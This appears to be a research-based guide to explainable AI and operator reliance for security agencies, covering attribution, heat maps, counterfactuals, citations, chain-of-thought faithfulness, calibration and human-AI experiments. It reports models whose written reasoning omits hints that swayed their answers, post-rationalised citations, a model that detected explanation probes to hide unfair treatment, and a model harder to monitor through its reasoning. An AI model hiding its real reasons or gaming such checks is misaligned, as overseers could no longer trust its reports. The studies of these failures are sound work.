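The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has published criteria for comparing them. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should meet four principles:

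| Principle | What it requires | How the message tool could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its result or process | It shows only the word "urgent" |
| Meaningful | The intended reader understands the explanation | It shows the operator 400 numerical weights |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the result | It credits the word "rifle" when the web form raised the score |
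| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | It scores a message in a language missing from its training data |

NIST calls faithfulness "explanation accuracy." NIST's principles can conflict. A full account of a neural network would be accurate but unreadable, while a tornado warning is short enough to act on but omits the forecasters' reasons. Phillips and colleagues also accept that some AI systems may not need explanations.

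### Interpretable models

The points table that gave the rifle message a 9 is an interpretable model. Decision trees, which send each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and regressions, which add up weighted facts, are also interpretable.

Such a model automatically meets the explanation accuracy principle because the operator reads the actual calculation, but it can still fail the other principles. Nobody can follow a tree with 2,000 branches, and the points table would flag a film review that mentions a gun and tonight's showing. A tester can check whether operators understand a model by asking them to predict the scores of new messages. On shift, an operator should be suspicious when the tool adds points for something she knows is irrelevant.

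Phillips and colleagues report that Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, disputes some researchers' view that agencies must give up accuracy to get a model people can follow. She argues that high-stakes decisions should not use a black box unless someone can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. That is very hard to prove, so a more practical demand is that the supplier build a simple model from the same data and compare the error rates. The simple model may well come close to the black box's accuracy on travel records with a few dozen columns, but it probably won't on photographs or speech, where the raw data are pixels and sound waves.

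### Feature attribution, with two facts about a traveller

When a model is too complex to follow, an agency can use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. One common method, LIME, makes many small changes to a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Another method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings.

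Suppose a border tool scores a traveller's risk from two facts. Fact A is that he paid for his ticket in cash, and fact B is that he gave an address from an old smuggling case. The score is 0.05 with neither fact, 0.20 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.60 with both. The Shapley value of a fact *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, S is any set of the other facts (including the empty set), |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the score when only those facts are present. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The formula averages how much the score rises when fact *i* is added, across every possible order of adding the facts one at a time. With two facts there are two orders, and each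 has a weight of one half.

| Order | Rise when A arrives | Rise when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | **0.30** | **0.25** |

The two values correctly add up to 0.55, the gap between 0.05 and 0.60, but they don't show that most of that increase comes from the two facts in combination. If each fact only added its own effect, the traveller's score would be 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.30, half his actual score. The formula splits the extra 0.30 evenly between A and B, so the officer sees two moderately suspicious facts instead of one suspicious pair. A tool that gave 0.35 for A alone and 0.30 for B alone, with no combined effect, would produce the same two Shapley values.

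This could lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the officer learns that the address is a large hotel, so fact B is irrelevant. Subtracting B's 0.25 from 0.60 gives her 0.35, but the tool's score for A alone is 0.20. If her agency searches everyone above 0.30, she will search a man whose corrected score is well below the cut-off. She would notice the problem if she removed the address and ran the tool again.

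With two facts, the screen can show all four scores. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so tools usually estimate the SHAP values, and a designer might show only the strongest pairs. The values also depend on the default that SHAP uses for a missing fact, so they will change if the developers take a frequent flyer as their ordinary traveller instead of a first-time visitor.

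A dishonest supplier can also manipulate an attribution. LIME's altered cases often look different from real ones, and Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a model detected the altered cases and applied a harmless rule to them. The explanation therefore looked fair while the model treated real cases unfairly. An operator is unlikely to notice this, but a tester might by comparing the scores of real travellers who differ in only one respect.

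### Heat maps for images

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the result, but it doesn't show why that part mattered. An analyst who sees a bright patch over a truck will probably assume that the tool recognised the truck, but the patch might look much the same if the tool had responded to a shadow or tyre tracks. Phillips and colleagues also cite research in which small changes to a picture greatly changed many such maps.

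Heat maps do not show when an input falls outside a system's knowledge limits. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a photograph of an apple and should reply that it found no bird. A classifier that always names a species could still produce a heat map for the apple, and the map would look as convincing as any other.

The analyst can test a saliency map by covering the bright area and running the picture again. If the score barely falls, the map highlighted an area that mattered little to the result. She should try several kinds of patch, since a black rectangle can itself affect the score. A tester can also replace the network's trained values with random ones. If the map still looks the same, it cannot reflect anything the network learnt. These checks are especially worthwhile for face matching, where an examiner may use the map to decide which parts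 of two faces to compare.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would have changed the result. For the traveller it might read, "Without the address match, the score would have been 0.20, below the cut-off." This gives the officer the correct answer about the hotel, which the Shapley values did not.

There are usually several such changes, and a tool may show only one. Removing the cash payment would also have lowered the traveller's score to 0.15, below the cut-off, but an officer who sees only the address might never check how he paid. Some suggested changes are useless, such as being ten years younger. The operator can check a counterfactual by making the change and rerunning the tool, if the tool always gives the same answer for the same input.

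Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a single rerun proves little. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 runs, gave the wrong range for the numbers the code would produce. After the software renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had evidently caused it.

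The team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. This was true for two target models and three families of predicting agent. A cause appeared explicitly in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

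Such tools can still be useful despite the experiment's result, since they have helped researchers find behaviour that others had deliberately trained into a model. But an agency that can edit the input and rerun the model should do that first. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at about $1 to $2, which is little to spend when a result is doubtful and the case is important.

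### Links to source documents

When a system writes a summary or an assessment, the most familiar explanation is a link to a source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three things a reader needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use.

Most links in AI-written reports now lead to a real page, but the page often doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports in response to 130 queries. Software matched each claim to its citation and retrieved the page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages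 supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The true figures may be better than these. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence was uncertain, and the researchers, who work for the consultancy PwC, reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Newer models have also appeared. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence.

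Many of the errors arise when software combines documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through three open-source research systems in which separate AI agents search, take notes and write. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts copied from single documents had lost important context. When an agent summarised all the results of a search, 62.0% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. The agent that wrote the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the reader. About 31% of these were statements not fully supported by the material it had received, and the rest were citation mistakes.

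These figures are approximate because they come from 20 research tasks and an automated judge that agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. They still suggest that a system should show the exact passage from the original document beside each claim. Hirsch and colleagues raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points when they gave the writing agent original extracts instead of notes and told it to avoid uncited information.

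A citation can support a claim even when the model did not take the claim from the cited source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation, in which the model produces an answer and then attaches a passage that seems to fit. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. In one example, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but moved its citation to the cartoon. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of the original model's citations moved this way, compared with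 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. All four models were small, so these rates may not apply to the large models that agencies now use.

Unfaithful citations become a serious problem when a source is discredited. If an informant turns out to have invented his reports, the analyst has to find every judgement that depended on him, and she may identify the wrong ones if she relies on the citations. For an important judgement, she can remove the cited report and run the system again. If the system gives the same answer with a different citation, the answer did not need that report.

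### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be unfaithful even when it appears to tell an operator what the model considered and why it rejected the alternatives. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) gives two reasons. The model may write the steps to justify an answer it has already settled on, or the steps may sound coherent but have no real connection to the answer.

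To measure faithfulness, researchers often plant a hint in a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

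The reasoning acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases, and the professor's opinion in 53.9%. Both cues resemble ordinary pressures in an agency. If an analyst mentions that her station chief thinks two reports describe the same man, the model may agree and give reasons that don't mention the chief's opinion.

Operators who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. An agency that stores only the answers therefore discards much of the evidence an investigator might need.

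Young's figures depend a good deal on the method of judging. A second method put the overall rate at 82.6%, and for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Leaving something out is different from stating something false, but if the professor's opinion changed the answer, an operator who never learns of it is missing the information she most needs.

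Reasoning can also mention a decision openly and still mislead. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of three models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source text. With texts the study classed as "opposing", 65.1% of the reasoning from a Claude model disputed the source, typically as misinformation, before the model departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its reasoning rated faithful. These are not the newest models, but such failures are a danger for an agency that needs an accurate summary of an extremist's message even when the message is false. An operator can catch them by comparing the output with the original text and instruction.

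A model's written reasoning does not necessarily become a better form of explanation as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor.

Written reasoning is still useful as an argument. If the model writes that both reports describe a man with a limp and place him in Leeds on Tuesday, the analyst can open the reports and check. The argument is as good as the evidence she finds, however the model arrived at it. But she can't use the same text to show that the station chief's opinion had no influence on the model. To test that, she has to remove the opinion and run the model again, preferably several times. People aren't a perfect standard either, since Phillips and colleagues conclude that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable.

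### Stated confidence and calibration

A stated confidence such as "90%" is the quickest explanation to read. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the results marked "90%" are correct. To check this, a tester groups past results by their stated confidence and counts how many in each group were correct. The table shows this check for 1,000 results from an imaginary face-matching tool.

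| Stated confidence | Matches | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 90% | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| 99% | 100 | 82 | 82% |

This tool's confidence scores overstate its accuracy, especially at the top of the scale, where operators are most likely to act without further checks. The agency can correct this without changing the model by displaying the observed accuracy instead. It should also allow for sampling error, because the last row has only 100 matches and the true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 90%.

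A tool can be well calibrated without being useful. This one was right 681 times out of 1,000, so it would be almost perfectly calibrated if it put "68%" beside every match, but the operator could not then tell the strong matches from the weak ones.

A calibration table, like the benefits agency's accuracy figures, applies only to cases similar to those used in testing. An operator should become suspicious when the tool's confidence stays high on a face too blurred for her to recognise. To meet the knowledge limits principle, the tool would have to reject the picture and say why.

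A percentage also doesn't show whether more information would help. Van Gerwen and colleagues distinguish between doubt caused by randomness and doubt caused by a lack of knowledge. A better photograph may settle a doubtful match, but perhaps no available evidence can show which of two roads a smuggler will choose tonight. With a brief note beside the number, such as "poor image", the operator would know whether it is worth asking for more information.

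### What an explanation can give away

Phillips and colleagues warn that one explanation may not expose how a system works, but several combined can. An outsider who could submit messages and see their scores could work out the points table with only four messages: one with no relevant words, and one each with a weapon, a time and a place. A full attribution for the rifle message would reveal all three values at once.

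Different forms of explanation can reveal different sensitive information. Counterfactuals can keep a model's inner workings secret, which makes them attractive to companies, but they also show a smuggler what to change to avoid detection. A source link can identify an informant, sometimes by its date alone. Some systems explain a result by showing similar examples from their training data, which might expose an intercepted message or a stranger's photograph to an uncleared reader. A heat map shows which part of a vehicle to cover. Even an honest statement of limits, such as "too dark to identify", shows people that they can avoid identification by coming at night.

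For uncleared readers, the agency can replace scores with broad bands, name a category such as "travel booking" instead of the cash payment, and limit how many explanations one person can request. It should also record what it has released, since two versions that are harmless separately may reveal a secret when combined.

The less precise version must still be true. If officers searched the traveller because of an informant's report, telling him it was because he paid in cash would be a deliberately unfaithful explanation. It is better to say that the agency is withholding some of its reasons. Officials need to use that wording routinely, because using it only in cases that involve informants would reveal that there was an informant.

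### Matching the form to the task

The table suggests a starting point for common tasks, assuming that the operator has the necessary clearance.

| Task | Form to start with | How to check it | What to keep from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tips or messages | A points table, or highlighted words if no simple model is accurate enough | Delete a highlighted word and rerun | The points and the cut-off |
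| Scoring travellers from records | Scores with and without each main fact, and for the strongest pairs | Correct a doubtful fact and rerun | The changes that would lower a score |
| Matching faces | Both photographs side by side, with a calibrated confidence | Test calibration on photographs of similar quality | The cut-off and the conditions that defeat the tool |
| Finding objects in imagery | The original image with a heat map | Cover the bright area and rerun | The features that trigger a detection |
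| Linking messages, records or tracks | The original material and the runner-up | Open both and compare them | The sources and the gaps in coverage |
| Translating | The original text beside the translation, with ambiguous words marked | Ask a linguist to check the phrases that matter | The fact that the agency has the text |
| Drafting assessments | The exact source passage beside each claim, with written reasoning as an argument to test | Read the passages, then remove a key source and rerun | The sources and the agency's interests |
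| Investigating a strange result | Counterfactual edits | Change one thing at a time and repeat each run | The weaknesses that the edits reveal |

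## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation that seems well suited to a task may still not improve operators' decisions. When the message tool highlights "tonight", the operator might read the message more closely and remember that the depot belongs to a film studio, or she might feel reassured and stop reading. An agency can only find out which happens by testing the explanation on the people who will use it.

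A test of whether explanations improve operators' decisions has to count two kinds of mistake separately, because an explanation can reduce one while increasing the other. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems failed to tell friendly aircraft from threats. The crews usually left the automatic settings on, and three people died. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

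### Setting up the test

The tester needs results for operators working without the system, the system working alone, operators who see only its output, and operators who see the output with an explanation. She should assign operators to groups at random. Comparing the last two groups shows what the explanation adds. If she leaves out the group that sees only the output, she will credit the explanation with whatever the output does by itself. Getting results for the system alone takes almost no work, since she only has to run it on the test cases.

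The test also needs enough cases where the system is wrong. If a tool is right 98% of the time, 100 ordinary cases will contain about two errors, too few to learn from. The tester can add errors that the tool made during validation, but frequent errors may make operators more watchful than they would be at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people overrelied more on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. The tester should therefore report separately how often operators accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, and weight these rates by the tool's real error rate when estimating accuracy. Even then, she will probably underestimate overreliance.

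Operators should have the same time per case as they would on shift, with the usual interruptions.

Researchers need to measure trust, reliance and accuracy separately. Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does with the tool's output, and accuracy is whether her final decision is correct. An operator who reviews 400 results an hour might tell a researcher that she distrusts the tool and still accept nearly everything it gives her.

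If an operator agrees with the tool, she may have relied on it or reached the same answer herself. Testers can tell which by recording her judgement before she sees the output. However, judging first may make her think more carefully. If operators see the output immediately in their real work, at least one test group should see it immediately too.

### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose operators must decide whether two photographs show the same person, and a tool answers correctly for 80 of 100 pairs. Because the question is yes-or-no, an operator who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one.

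| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 20 | 8 | 3 |
| **Correct decisions, out of 100** | **68 + 8 = 76** | **76 + 3 = 79** |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 12 ÷ 80 = 15% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |

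With explanations, operators made three more correct decisions but caught 3 of the tool's errors, compared with 8 without explanations. An agency that measured only accuracy would miss this decline and conclude that explanations had helped. Both groups did worse than accepting the tool's answer for every pair, which would have given 80 correct decisions.

The explanations mainly made operators more willing to agree. Operators accepted 93 answers with explanations, compared with 80 without, and became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accepted 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. With explanations, they accepted 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, so the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 10.

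The explanations prevented eight rejections of right answers but led to five more acceptances of wrong ones, so whether they are an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, operators would do less harm without the explanations. An agency should decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to favour a particular figure.

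The result also depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose the agency moves it to a checkpoint with poor lighting, where it is right only 60 times in 100, and operators keep accepting its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They would make 67 correct decisions in 100 without explanations and 63 with them. At these rates, explanations improve operators' accuracy only if the tool is right more than about 71% of the time.

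### The scorecard's test with officers and analysts

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would trust a tool more if its designers had aimed for high scores on MAST, the scorecard based on the nine analytic standards. They also measured how well people worked with the tool. Two of MAST's creators, Erik Blasch and James Sung, were on the team and helped recruit participants.

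The team built two tools, each in a "high" version with features meant to earn top ratings and a "low" version with just enough features to do the job. The first tool, Facewise, compares the photograph on an identity document with one supposedly taken at an airport checkpoint. The low version showed only a match or mismatch result and the document's expiry date. The high version added a confidence score, warnings about doubtful results and expired documents, the facial features that mattered most to the result, and details of the training data.

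The participants were 146 security officers from three US airports, 73 for each version. They judged 80 pairs of faces, giving their own answer before seeing the tool's. The researchers chose many difficult pairs, largely from a set of photographs of siblings. The tool had been right on 95% of ordinary test images but only about 56% of the difficult set. Officers knew the tool could be wrong, but not how often.

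The second tool, READIT, groups and summarises news reports. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from DHS had about an hour to find a terrorist plot in news from a fictional city and write a 250-word report. Some of the documents were red herrings. Eleven analysts had the high version, which let them open the original articles and read about the model and its data. The other twelve had summaries without the underlying articles.

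The participants rated each standard from 1 to 4 instead of MAST's usual 0 to 3, so totals could run from 9 to 36. Trust was measured on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Measure | Facewise high | Facewise low | p-value | READIT high | READIT low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total | 26.5 | 21.0 | <0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
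| Trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.010 | 274 | 214 | 0.137 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 0.097 | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 | 0.505 |

The officers trusted the high version of Facewise more on one questionnaire, but the difference on the other could easily be due to chance. The analysts' overall trust did not differ significantly on either questionnaire, although those with the high version of READIT found it more credible and were more confident that it would help with their task. Neither high version significantly improved performance, and analysts with the low version of READIT wrote slightly better reports on average.

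The extra features may still have been useful. For Facewise, the published averages and spreads are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about half a percentage point worse to four and a half points better. For READIT, the groups were so small that the high version could plausibly have made reports two points worse or one point better on the five-point scale. The scoring was also uncertain, because the two researchers who scored the reports agreed on about 74% of them.

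The difference in MAST ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire described the tool's features beside each question. Officers with the low version were told that it did not indicate its confidence just before they rated it on uncertainty. People who gave high MAST ratings also tended to report more trust, but they filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, so a good overall impression of the tool could have raised every answer.

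Salehi and colleagues did not analyse whether officers' trust matched the tool's reliability, although they note that Facewise would allow this analysis. The two-point rise in accuracy could therefore hide a fall in the number of errors officers caught, as in the example above. Their experiment also had no group that worked without a tool. They conclude that it is still an open question whether MAST has any connection with appropriate trust. An agency should not treat a high MAST score as proof that its operators will make good decisions.

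### Redesigning the summary tool by the same standards

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same group designed READIT using a nine-step method, also called PADTHAI-MM, that turns the analytic standards into features. Designers choose the tool's tasks, set a target rating for each standard, sketch features to reach those targets and combine them into a mock-up. People outside the team rate the mock-up, then the designers revise it and build a working prototype. Likely users try the prototype before the team decides whether to continue.

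The first READIT was meant to summarise social media posts for analysts watching public opinion. The team showed mock-ups to 43 people recruited online, who watched a recorded demonstration but could not use the tool. The 17 who saw the high version rated it higher on eight of the nine standards and trusted it more than the 26 who saw the low version. Despite these ratings, pilot participants and officials advising the project doubted that the tool would be a credible prototype for real analysts. The team also had no suitable data for the task, so they changed it to finding a terrorist plot in news reports and added topic charts and a timeline.

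The 23 analysts who tried the new prototype were the same ones as in Salehi and colleagues' study, so their results are not separate evidence. Cohen and colleagues do add that analysts with the high version took about ten minutes longer to finish. That is a lot of extra time for a task of roughly an hour, given that their reports were no better.

Testers should check that people understand an explanation. READIT, for example, charted each topic as a bubble, with larger bubbles for topics that came up more often. In pilot tests, people who weren't analysts took the size to mean importance, which could mislead anyone looking for a plot that appears in only a few articles. The team explained the chart in an introductory video but never tested whether the analysts understood the chart. They could have found out by asking a single question, such as "What does a large bubble mean?"

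PADTHAI-MM sensibly advises designers to measure reliance and the quality of decisions. But the team stopped after concluding that READIT had met its goals for functions and ratings, because the tool was for research. An agency planning to use READIT should also make better reports a goal.

Both studies are more useful as examples of how to run a test than as evidence about current software. READIT generated its summaries with PEGASUS, a model from 2020, while an analyst today can question a language model about the articles at length. That could make checking easier or make a wrong summary more persuasive, and an agency would have to run the comparison again to find out which.

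### Identifying aircraft against the clock

Horowitz and Kahn studied reliance on advice and did not test explanations. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked them to use the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which part of each picture was hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer.

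The instructions attributed the advice to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

The main finding was that, among participants who received AI advice, those with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers. Their estimated chance of changing an answer was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

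If they are right, an hour's introduction to AI might make operators less careful than no introduction. But the study didn't randomly assign participants' knowledge of AI, and people who read about AI may differ in other ways from people who don't. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily overreliance, since the new answer may be correct. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

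### What the combined experiments show

Single experiments like these are often too small to support firm conclusions, so some researchers have combined many of them in meta-analyses. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, so a g of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

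People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an officer does when she accepts or rejects a match. Adding an explanation or confidence level made no significant difference.

The results depended largely on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment, people and AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the same researchers used bird photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. If so, an operator who can't judge a case herself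 may be a weak safeguard, however good the explanation is.

Most of those systems were older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. They found much the same pattern: people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from far fewer results because few experiments had tested the AI alone.

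This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because in the example of 100 cases, explanations increased accuracy even though operators caught fewer errors. The studies that included explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

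Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people did better with an explained AI output than with no help, but that explanations added only a small gain over the output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. Haag also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference by itself, so an agency shouldn't assume that changing from a heat map to a counterfactual will fix a tool whose explanations don't help.

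### From volunteers to trained officers

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers who do not screen travellers or approve strikes. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, argues that research on reliance has largely neglected realistic decisions. Volunteers may have little at stake, and they rarely do the task for months, so they have less time to become skilled at it or bored with it.

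Horowitz and Kahn thought the public would be a fair substitute in their experiment, because identifying aircraft is a simple task that fairly junior personnel would do. Their later work with Samotin suggests otherwise. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

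In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, background in AI and some other differences, they estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

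This is the best evidence here that military training might reduce overreliance, but it isn't proof. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become part of ordinary life. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task had not changed, but people's expectations of AI probably had. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey, and none had yet served as officers.

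The results for underreliance are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds. But the cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). It therefore probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

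Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so a false claim about testing would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

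The airport officers, like many earlier volunteers, trusted a tool more without performing significantly better, so the general pattern seems to carry over to professionals. The numbers seem to carry over less well, and the gap between cadets and the public is large enough that an agency shouldn't borrow an overreliance rate from a survey. It needs to measure its own officers on their own task. Analysts who spend weeks on an assessment need a different test from officers who have ten seconds to compare two faces.

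### Remedies and what they cost

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. But checking takes time, and *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* also concludes that engaging users helps but has a downside.

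The simplest way to make operators think is to have them decide before they see the output. Salehi and colleagues required this in both versions of Facewise because their earlier work had found that it increased accuracy. Their results therefore show how the extra features affected officers who had already made their own judgment. The features might help more, or do more harm, when officers see the tool's answer immediately.

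Judging first takes a lot of time when the queue is long. If examiners spent an extra 30 seconds on each of the 4,300 calls and tips the FBI receives on an average day, they would need about 36 more hours of work a day. Limiting the rule to the one tip in ten with the most serious possible consequences would cut this to under four hours. Judging first also works only if the operator is able to form a judgement. An analyst who doesn't read Arabic can't judge an Arabic text before she opens the translation.

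Agencies can also withhold the AI's answer from the operator. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, point out that people often ignore good advice and follow bad advice, and may lose their own skills. They report that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. In one such arrangement, the agency accepts an answer if the operator's and the tool's answers match, and otherwise asks a second operator to decide.

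Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, each operator is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, the first operator and the tool would agree on the right answer 56 times, agree on a wrong one 6 times and disagree 38 times. The second operator would settle about 27 of the disagreements correctly, for a total of about 83 correct answers. That is better than the tool alone, but it takes 138 human judgements. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the operators and the tool tend to make mistakes on the same cases, such as blurred photographs.

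Agencies can also divide the work between the AI and the operator. An AI might find every report that mentions a particular van, while the analyst decides what the van was doing. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that divided the work had better results, both against people alone and against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This finding is promising but exploratory. The earlier analysis had only three experiments of this kind, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

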